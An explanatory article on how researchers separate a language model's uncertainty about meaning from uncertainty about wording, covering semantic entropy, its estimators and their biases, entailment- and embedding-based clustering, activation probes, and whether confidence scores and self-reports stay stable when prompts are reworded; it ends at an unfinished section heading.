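# Meaning and wording in language model outputs: semantic uncertainty and the stability of self-reports under rephrasing

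## What does it mean for an output to depend on meaning rather than wording?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. If a user asks a model for the capital of France three times, it may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". These replies are worded differently but give the same answer. A user can also word the question in many ways without changing what it asks. Researchers have to deal with this difference between wording and meaning whenever they try to find out how certain a model is of an answer, or whether its statements about itself carry any information.

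An output depends on meaning rather than wording when its content stays the same if the prompt is rephrased but changes if the prompt's meaning changes. Testing this requires first knowing where the variation in a model's output comes from.

### From tokens to answers

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short chunks that can be a whole word, part of a word, a character, or a single byte. A token in Anthropic's Claude models is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary* for developers.

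A model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. It runs the model again on the longer text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

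The probability of a whole string $s$ in reply to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in light of the tokens before it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose a language model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If it gives "Charles" probability 0.8 as the first token and "Darwin" probability 0.95 after that, then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.76. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so longer strings tend to be less probable. A correct full sentence can therefore easily be less probable than a short wrong answer.

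How much the sampled answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The network's raw output is a score $u_i$ for each token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before that step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which makes the most likely token even more likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which in principle produces the same string every time. But Anthropic warns developers that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. On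 some models, the user also no longer has full control of the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the parameters that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail. Anyone who studies a commercial model should therefore expect some variation unrelated to the prompt.

Suppose a model answers the French question with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. These numbers come from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how a model's probability spreads over meanings instead of strings. Ten samples from this model might contain five of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one "London". Counting strings makes the model look very uncertain, because its most common answer appears only half the time, but nine of the ten answers mean the same thing.

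If we replace "It's Paris" with "Rome" and keep the three probabilities the same, the model really does name its most likely city only half the time. Because the probabilities are identical in both cases, we can only tell the cases apart by looking at what the answers mean.

### Words, grammar and meaning

Kuhn and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between a sentence's lexical form (the particular words in it), its syntax (its grammatical structure), and its semantic content (what it means). "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" use the same words in a different order, so they differ only in syntax. Wahle's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, illustrates a purely lexical difference with "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish". These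 sentences have the same structure and differ only in two verbs.

Neither kind of difference is a good guide to whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from Wahle's first sentence keeps seven of its eight words but reverses the advice, giving "Do postpone what you seek to do". Wahle also pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do" and counts them as the same in meaning, although they share no words. A program that compared these sentences by shared words would get both cases wrong.

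Wahle defines paraphrases as two units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. This definition can be hard to apply. Even the procrastination pair differs slightly in meaning, because "stop" suggests that the person has already been putting things off and "avoid" doesn't. Whether two phrasings mean the same thing often depends on context. "Financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about deposits but not in one about a moored boat. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. "My dog is sick" can replace "My chihuahua is sick" without losing information only if the listener knows that the speaker has one dog.

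Kuhn and colleagues judge sameness of meaning relative to the question. The word "Paris" doesn't state anything on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. They treat semantic equivalence as a mathematical equivalence relation: every string is equivalent to itself, equivalence runs in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. These conditions let one sort all possible answers into separate groups, one per meaning, and add up the probability in each. Everyday sameness of meaning is looser, since a chain of near-paraphrases can end far from the original meaning. Kuhn and colleagues concede that theories of meaning are contested, but argue that many of the disputes can be set aside for a specific model in a specific use. That seems fair for quiz questions, where it is usually clear whether two replies name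 the same city, but it is a bigger assumption for a question such as "How are you?"

### The output side and the input side

The distinction between wording and meaning applies to both outputs and prompts. To study outputs, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed, samples many answers and checks whether they differ in phrasing or in content. To study prompts, the researcher changes the prompt's phrasing or content and observes the effect on the answer. Any deliberate change to the prompt is a perturbation, and a paraphrase is a perturbation meant to preserve the meaning.

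Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured both sides on the same problems. One of their examples shows how large the input-side effect can be. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly chose E from five options on a competition question about a complex number. The researchers then posed the question in seven other versions that kept the mathematics intact. The model still chose E when they rephrased the opening words and when they changed only the typesetting of the equation. It chose A when they put the equation before the question, laid the problem out under headings, or set the options in a table. Their software could not extract an answer for the other two versions, one written as a dialogue and one in Chinese.

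Bao and colleagues score consistency as the share of pairs of versions that agree. Seven versions make 21 pairs. The two Es give one agreeing pair and the three As give three, and an unreadable answer counts as agreeing with nothing, so the consistency is 4/21, or about 0.19. The score does not distinguish unreadable answers from conflicting ones, though it may be useful to separate them, since a reply that the software cannot parse may still contain the right answer. With only one answer per version, differences in wording may also not explain all the disagreement, because a model that samples its tokens can answer E and then A to the same text. Separating these two sources of variation requires repeating the unchanged question as well, so the output-side measurement serves as a baseline for the input-side one.

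Inconsistency across rewordings and semantic entropy seem to measure something in common. On two sets of competition problems, Bao and colleagues compared each signal from a given model with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. Inconsistency across rewordings had an average rank correlation with that share of 0.56 on one set and 0.53 on the other. Semantic entropy reached about 0.51 on both. The average uncertainty over single next tokens, which takes no account of meaning, reached 0.26 and 0.24. The comparison is imperfect because the token measure covers eight models and the other two cover four. Still, the gap is wide, as one would expect if much of the token-level uncertainty is about phrasing.

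An input's wording and meaning can each change or stay fixed, which makes four cases. The table gives an example of each and shows what an ideal system would do.

| | Meaning unchanged | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording unchanged | The same question twice in the same context. The content of the answer stays the same. | "Is the bank safe?" after a talk about savings, then after a talk about mooring a boat. The answer follows the context. |
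| Wording changed | "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" The content stays the same. | "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?" The answer changes, however small the edit. |

Some questions, though, have no single right answer. If the prompt is "Name a colour", an ideal system may well produce "blue" once and "green" the next time, but the spread of colours over many samples should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. A change of meaning also doesn't always call for a new answer, because the answer only has to be correct for the new question. "What is the largest city in France?" means something different from "What is the capital of France?", but the correct answer to both is "Paris".

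People who test models tend to concentrate on the bottom left cell, the paraphrases, and it is easy to read too much into a good result there. A system that outputs "Paris" whatever the prompt would pass every paraphrase test, and so would a model that attaches "90% sure" to every answer. Only the tests in the right-hand column, where the meaning changes, would reveal the problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore tests confidence scores for both robustness and sensitivity. A score is robust if it stays the same when someone rewords the prompt and the answer is unchanged, and it is sensitive if it moves when the answer changes in meaning.

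### Confidence and other self-reports

A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, such as a confidence score it puts into words or a description of its preferences or current state. The term does not imply that the statement is true or that the model feels anything.

Verbalized confidence is a model's own statement of how likely its answer is to be right. Bao and colleagues ask for it as a number from 0 to 100 in one version and as one of five labels, from "very sure" to "very unsure", in another. Even asking for a number involves decisions about wording. The prompts in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) give the model sample answers with a score attached, such as option (b) with a confidence of 5, and the experimenters compared several sample scores before choosing one.

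Such scores are commonly graded by calibration and AUROC, which measure different things. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model marks as 70% likely are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that puts 70% on every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the errors. If a model is wrong half the time and puts 98% on its right answers and 97% on its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is very poor.

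Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC for free-form answers because wording complicates calibration. A model assigns a probability to one string, but checking the calibration of that probability would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, and nobody can list them all.

A probe uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text, instead of the words the model produces. To build one, researchers take the activations for many examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a small classifier or a single direction that predicts the label from those numbers. A probe can still depend on wording. For example, if the true statements happen to be shorter than the false ones, the probe may detect length instead of truth.

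Rewording a prompt is a simple first check on whether a model's self-report reflects anything lasting in the model. If a stated preference changes with an irrelevant phrase, it is poor evidence of anything lasting, because the phrase is only part of that prompt. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models a wellbeing questionnaire under several perturbations. They argue that stability across prompts with the same meaning would be evidence that a model responds to what the prompt means, and so may be giving a genuine report.

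Stable self-reports may reveal a model's preferences, but Tagliabue and Dung say that the model must also have preferences it can introspect, understand the question, and be motivated to answer accurately. A stock reply that a company has trained into its model could survive every rewording without meeting any of these conditions. An unstable report doesn't prove that there is no underlying state, since the model might have the state but be unable to describe it. Rewording can also change the question. Tagliabue and Dung asked models in one prompt to talk about any topic they "like" and in two others what they would "most like" to discuss. They point out that these are distinct questions, because only the second requires a ranking.

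Human answers also depend on wording. Survey researchers have known for decades that more people will decline to "allow" something than will agree to "forbid" it, although both answers support the same policy. Some scholars think such shifts suggest that many respondents make up an opinion on the spot, while others treat them as noise around an existing opinion. There are other reasons to think that people hold lasting opinions about some things, but whether a model has anything lasting to report is part of the question.

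## How can uncertainty about meaning be measured apart from uncertainty about phrasing?

Kuhn and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meaning separately from uncertainty about phrasing. They add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning, then calculate the entropy over the different meanings.

### Entropy over strings and over meanings

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log p$, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome gets rarer. Entropy is the average surprise. For the strings $s$ that a model might produce in reply to a prompt $x$, it is

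$$H(S \mid x) = -\sum_s p(s \mid x) \log p(s \mid x)$$

This is the sequence entropy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

In the earlier example, the model answers the question about France's capital with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The three strings contribute 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230 nats, so the sequence entropy is 0.94 nats. Replacing "It's Paris" with "Rome" at the same probability would leave the sequence entropy unchanged.

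To bring meaning in, Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning $c$ as the sum over all the strings that express it, and then apply the entropy formula to meanings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

"Paris" and "It's Paris" now merge into one meaning with probability 0.9, "London" still has probability 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. In the version with "Rome", nothing merges, so the semantic entropy stays at 0.94 nats.

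### Splitting the total

The difference between 0.94 and 0.33 is the uncertainty about phrasing, and a short derivation shows that the split is exact. Since every string belongs to exactly one meaning, the probability of a string is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

$$p(s \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(s \mid c, x)$$

Taking $-\log$ of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the surprise of a string equals the surprise of its meaning plus the surprise of its wording. Averaging over all strings gives the chain rule for entropy:

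$$H(S \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(S \mid C, x)$$

The first term on the right is the semantic entropy. The second is the uncertainty about wording that remains after the meaning is settled. In the Paris example, a model that is going to say Paris uses the short form five times in nine and the longer form four times in nine, which is worth 0.687 nats. That happens 90% of the time, and "London" has only one phrasing, so the second term is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618. Adding the semantic entropy of 0.325 gives 0.943. (With two decimals, 0.33 and 0.62 seem to make 0.95, but that's only rounding.)

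The wording term can't be negative, so semantic entropy can never exceed sequence entropy. The two are equal only if each meaning has a single phrasing, as in the "Rome" case. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) proves the same inequality for communication systems. In its worked example, six symbols have an entropy of 2.471 bits and the four meanings they express have an entropy of 1.971 bits, so the choice among synonyms accounts for the other half a bit. The inequality is guaranteed only if both entropies come from the same distribution. Semantic entropy measured at one temperature may well exceed sequence entropy measured at a lower one.

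Wording can account for much of the uncertainty in ordinary prose. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) applies the same kind of split to stories. The researchers had GPT-4 reword a story clause by clause while keeping the meaning, then gave a language model the reworded version and measured how surprising each original clause still was. Since the model already had the meaning, the remaining surprise had to come from the wording. Meaning made up roughly half the information in a clause, on average between 10 and 22 bits per clause. The method may understate the wording share somewhat, because a paraphrase that keeps some of the original words also gives the model part of the wording.

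### Sampling and clustering

Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so semantic entropy has to be estimated from a sample. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to the same prompt, usually ten, sort them into clusters by meaning, and compute an entropy from the probabilities of the clusters.

The sorting relies on two-way entailment, where two answers mean the same thing if each follows from the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers belong in separate clusters. A much smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the program merges two answers only if DeBERTa outputs "entailment" in both directions. The program puts the question in front of each answer so that the single word "Paris" can entail "She was born in Paris".

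The program rarely compares all 45 pairs that ten answers make. It assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so it compares a new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster. Each comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model, so most of the extra computing time for semantic entropy goes into generating ten answers instead of one.

A wrong merge or split changes the entropy, so Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand for each of two question sets and compared DeBERTa's classifications with their labels. The classifications were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in their appendix).

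### Is the 2023 estimator unbiased?

For the third step, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster and then use this formula, where $|C|$ is the number of distinct clusters in the sample:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

They are mistaken in describing the formula as an unbiased estimator, which is one whose average over many repeated samples equals the true semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is the average surprise across meanings, with each meaning weighted by its probability. Averaging the surprise over all ten *answers* would respect this weighting, because likely meanings turn up more often. The formula averages over *clusters*, so a cluster with nine answers counts no more than a cluster with one.

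In the Paris example, suppose we know the probabilities of the two meanings, 0.9 and 0.1, exactly. Whenever both meanings appear in the sample, the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20 nats. The true entropy is 0.33, and no distribution over two meanings can have an entropy above 0.69. About 35% of ten-answer samples will contain no "London", and for those the formula gives 0.11. Its average over repeated samples is 0.82, about two and a half times the true entropy.

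The formula's estimate can also rise as the true entropy falls. If a sample contains two meanings, the formula gives 0.69 nats when they are equally likely, 1.20 when the split is 90 to 10, and 2.31 when it is 99 to 1. The true entropy in these cases is 0.69, 0.33 and 0.06.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, identified the error. The formula would be correct if the clusters were random draws from the distribution over meanings, but they are a list of the meanings that came up. The formula can still be useful for ranking questions, because it correctly gives $\log K$ for $K$ equally likely meanings and tends to increase as a model produces more clusters. Much of what it measures is probably the number of different answers.

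### What the first experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, a now outdated family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer without a supporting passage, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which come with a passage containing the answer. The largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. A program marked an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with a reference answer. The program's marks agreed with human marks on 96% of a TriviaQA sample and 89% of a CoQA sample.

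Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. When the largest model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. The CoQA figures were 1.77 and 1.27. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

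One alternative is plain sequence entropy. Another is length-normalised entropy, which uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total for the string, so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long. For example, "Charles Darwin", with token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, scores 0.87 instead of 0.76. Kuhn and colleagues also tried the average word overlap among the sampled answers, which treats paraphrases with few words in common as disagreement. Finally, they listed the sampled answers in a prompt as brainstormed ideas, proposed one of them and asked the model whether it was true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True".

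With the largest model, semantic entropy beat all of these on both sets, but its lead over length-normalised entropy was small (0.828 against 0.802 on TriviaQA and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA). Asking the model did far worse, but this was a weak test because the method came from work on a 52-billion-parameter model with twenty worked examples in the prompt, while Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller model and only ten examples.

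Aichberger and colleagues later reran most of the comparison with a stricter marking rule. They also added TruthfulQA, a set of over 800 questions that call for whole-sentence answers. Their AUROC figures for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, with ten answers per question, were:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | 0.812 | 0.698 | 0.542 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.799 | 0.732 | 0.482 |
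| Semantic entropy, 2023 estimator | 0.817 | 0.745 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy, clusters weighted by probability | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.864 |

The chain rule helps explain the pattern, because removing the wording term should help most when that term is large. TriviaQA answers are mostly a word or a short phrase, and semantic entropy barely improves on sequence entropy there. The improvement is larger on CoQA, which has some longer answers.

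The TruthfulQA column is harder to interpret. The 2023 estimator does worse than guessing there, and the jump to 0.864 seems too big to come from better weighting alone. Aichberger and colleagues mention that their results improved when they took the logarithm of the raw cluster probabilities instead of the rescaled ones. Their corrected score may therefore differ slightly from the textbook entropy, and that difference may explain some of the gain.

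They also tried to find rare meanings deliberately. Their method finds the token in a first answer whose replacement would most change the meaning, swaps in a likely alternative and lets the model finish the sentence. It then reweights the results, because the answers no longer appear at their natural rates. After ten answers on CoQA, this had produced 74% more clusters than ordinary sampling. But for the largest model the AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA and from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA.

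### The 2024 version

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, replaced the estimator. They rescale the cluster probabilities so that they sum to one, and weight the surprise of each cluster by its probability:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j \mid x)} \qquad\qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

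In the Paris example, this estimate gives the correct value, 0.33, whenever both meanings appear in the sample, and zero when "London" is missing. Its average over samples of ten answers is 0.21, which is now too low because the estimate can't include a meaning that is missing from the sample.

The rescaling is necessary because Farquhar and colleagues also normalise for length, and length-normalised scores aren't probabilities. "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" might each score above 0.8, so their sum would exceed one. Rescaling makes the scores sum to one, but they still aren't the rates at which the model produces each meaning, so the exact split into content and phrasing no longer applies.

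A second version, discrete semantic entropy, avoids this problem and doesn't need the model's output probabilities. It estimates the probability of each meaning as its share of the sampled answers. Nine answers of Paris and one of London give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33 nats. As the number of samples grows, these shares approach the model's actual probabilities for each meaning, so the result approaches the true semantic entropy, provided the clusters are right. With few samples the estimate is coarse. Ten answers can't give any value between zero and 0.33, and the maximum is 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version because GPT-4's output probabilities weren't available at the time, and found that it did about as well as the standard one.

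The method is designed to detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the correct mutation on one run and a similar but incorrect one on the next. By design, the method does not detect errors that a model repeats every time.

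The experiments covered six open chat models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five sets of questions that included biology and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences without a supporting passage, and GPT-3.5 replaced DeBERTa for judging entailment. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was correct. A classifier trained on the models' activations to predict correct answers reached 0.687.

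Semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy is about 0.10 here, compared with 0.03 or less in 2023. Longer answers are a likely reason, though the models and the entailment judge had also changed. In one case, LLaMA 2 answered a question about refineries and power stations with three sentences that were structured differently but all named the industrial sector of construction. Sequence entropy flagged the answer as a probable confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

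### Long texts

Sorting whole paragraphs by meaning doesn't work well, because two paragraphs may agree on some claims but not others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work either. When a model writes a biography, the next sentence may be about the person's family on one run and their career on another. These sentences differ in meaning only because the model can present its facts in different orders.

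Farquhar and colleagues score each factual claim in a text by turning it into questions. One model splits the text into separate claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average over its six questions. For these short answers, they go back to DeBERTa with a looser rule, which merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

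One test of discrete semantic entropy used GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and it also did better overall than a version of the brainstorming prompt. The test was small, and its questions were a weak point because some missed the obvious part of the claim.

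*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method that doesn't involve generating questions. It samples 25 new responses to the same prompt, uses DeBERTa to classify each one as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the claim, and computes the entropy over those three groups. This takes less compute, but the score is harder to interpret. The entropy is 0.69 nats if half the responses support the claim and the rest don't mention it, even though none contradict it, and zero if all 25 contradict it.

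### Reading semantic entropy from activations

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's activations already contain the information that the ten answers reveal. They train a probe without needing to know the correct answers. They run a model on each question and save its activations at one layer and one token, then separately sample ten answers and compute the discrete semantic entropy. (Their printed formula divides by the number of clusters, but the text makes clear that they mean the number of answers.) They use a threshold to label each question as high or low entropy, and train a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations.

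The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 across five models and four question sets. They did only slightly worse with activations from the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. A single pass over the question can therefore predict fairly well whether the answers will disagree in meaning.

Some of this success may come from shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues found that the probes did extremely well on biology questions for Llama-2-7B, even in its early layers. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question. In a second experiment, they gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Reassuringly, the probe's predicted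 entropy fell too, although it was trained without passages.

The probes can also flag wrong answers. They did about as well as probes that Kossen and colleagues trained to predict correctness when the questions were of a familiar kind, and 2 to 11 AUROC points better (on a scale of 100) when they were not, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from the model's activations than correctness, which depends on outside facts. Sampling ten answers still worked better than any of the probes.

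### Use in 2025 and 2026

Semantic entropy is now a standard baseline for newer methods, mostly in a form close to the original. *BaseCal* (2026) uses ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, the setting that worked best in the 2023 experiments. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, includes the probability-weighted version but replaces the entailment model DeBERTa with RoBERTa, because DeBERTa wouldn't run in its software. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists semantic entropy probes alongside newer probes for long texts.

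Results on newer models are mixed. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on LLaMA 3.1 8B, with twenty samples per question. Both versions of semantic entropy were among the best on TriviaQA and on school mathematics problems. They did badly on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, where asking the model about its answer worked better. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825 in its best run. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also combines semantic entropy with another signal, the token probabilities of the answers already sampled to compute it.

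Other researchers have replaced the clusters with degrees of similarity. Kernel language entropy, as Xia and colleagues describe it, takes a matrix of pairwise similarities between the sampled answers, scales it so that its diagonal sums to one, and applies the entropy formula to its eigenvalues. If every similarity is either 1 or 0, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers, and the result equals discrete semantic entropy. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.56 nats, compared with zero for paraphrases and 0.69 for different answers. The method suits answers that overlap in meaning without being equivalent.

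*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also groups samples by meaning, but instead of computing an entropy, it takes the largest cluster as the model's answer and that cluster's share of the samples as the model's confidence, which is 0.9 in the Paris example. Unlike an entropy, this share can be compared directly with how often the model is right. The method also avoids Kuhn and colleagues' objection to measuring calibration on free-form answers, because counting samples estimates the total probability of a meaning without a list of its phrasings.

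All these numbers depend on how the answers are sampled.

The temperature matters most. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that tuning it alone improved both the calibration of cluster-based confidence and the usefulness of semantic entropy, and worked better than more elaborate corrections. A semantic entropy of 0.5 nats at one temperature therefore isn't comparable to 0.5 nats at another. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), chat models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain, which leaves little for semantic entropy to measure.

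## When do measures of semantic uncertainty go wrong?

An estimate of semantic entropy can be wrong because the sample of answers is too small or because the program that sorts them by meaning makes mistakes. Even a perfect estimate would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

### One meaning split into several

Two-way entailment can be too strict a test of sameness. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs of answers that the entailment model DeBERTa keeps apart:

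| Topic | First answer | Second answer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mitochondria do | "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells." | "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body." | 0.974 |
| What happens to heated ice | "Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water." | "When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling." | 0.893 |
| What mammals share | "Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur." | "All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair." | 0.927 |

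DeBERTa is arguably right about the mitochondria pair, because the second answer implies the first but adds a detail, "in the body", that the first leaves open. The mammals pair is similar, since the second answer adds examples. In both cases the problem is the criterion, which treats an extra detail as a different meaning. The ice pair looks more like an ordinary mistake by DeBERTa, because in both answers the ice turns into water and then boils.

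A false split raises the entropy. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the program puts one of them in its own cluster, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats instead of zero. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues use for short answers would probably merge the mitochondria pair. But it accepts entailment in only one direction, so "She was born in France" matches both "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Lyon", which contradict each other. The clusters can therefore depend on which answer comes first.

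Grewal and colleagues drop the clusters and use a graded measure. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 if they point in the same direction. For $M$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_M$, the uncertainty is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

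$$1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If the similarity were 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for answers with different meanings, nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London" would score 0.2, because 9 of the 45 pairs differ. In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, so an extra detail in an answer raises the score only slightly instead of counting as a new meaning.

With three small chat models and five answers per question, this score matched or beat semantic entropy on all three question sets. Part of the improvement is a trade-off, because the score accepts more wrong answers as well as more right ones. On NQ Open, a set of real user queries, Grewal and colleagues picked the best cut-off for each score and treated answers below it as reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching from semantic entropy to the new score raised the share of right answers accepted from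 65% to 78% and the share of wrong answers accepted from 17% to 26%. The gap between the two shares widened by only about 3 percentage points for Llama, 4 for Phi 3.5 and 7 for Mistral 7B.

Two outputs can also be similar without being equivalent. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "The drug lowers blood pressure" contradict each other, but they share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together.

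McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of sorting with human labels in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They collected 131 questions with more than one right answer, sampled 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini, and had one person sort the answers by meaning. Then they sorted the same answers by two-way entailment, judged by either DeBERTa or GPT-4o-mini, and by grouping embeddings within a chosen distance of each other.

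Two-way entailment came closest to the human labels on five of six comparisons. On questions where the sampled answers had several meanings, DeBERTa agreed with the human annotator on 85% of answer pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 84%, and the best embedding setting on 82%. A looser distance setting lowered the embeddings' agreement to 66%. On the remaining questions, the annotator had put all 100 answers in one group, so any split was an error. DeBERTa wrongly separated 11% of those pairs, and GPT-4o-mini and the best embedding setting about 20%, which is the share separated when one answer in ten is set apart from the rest. The test is small, with one annotator and questions that can be answered in a few words. It also covers only clusters built from embeddings, not the averaged similarity that Grewal and colleagues propose.

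A middle course is to keep the entailment model but use its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. One such measure, which McCabe and colleagues include in their tests, treats the answers as points in a network. The link between two answers is as strong as the average of their two entailment probabilities. The program computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix that describes the network, its normalised Laplacian, and adds them up as follows:

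$$\sum_i \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

If the answers fall into clear-cut groups, the sum equals the number of groups. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.33 meanings, if each has a similarity of 1 to itself. A doubtful pair therefore doesn't have to count as exactly one meaning or two.

### How judge errors limit any estimate

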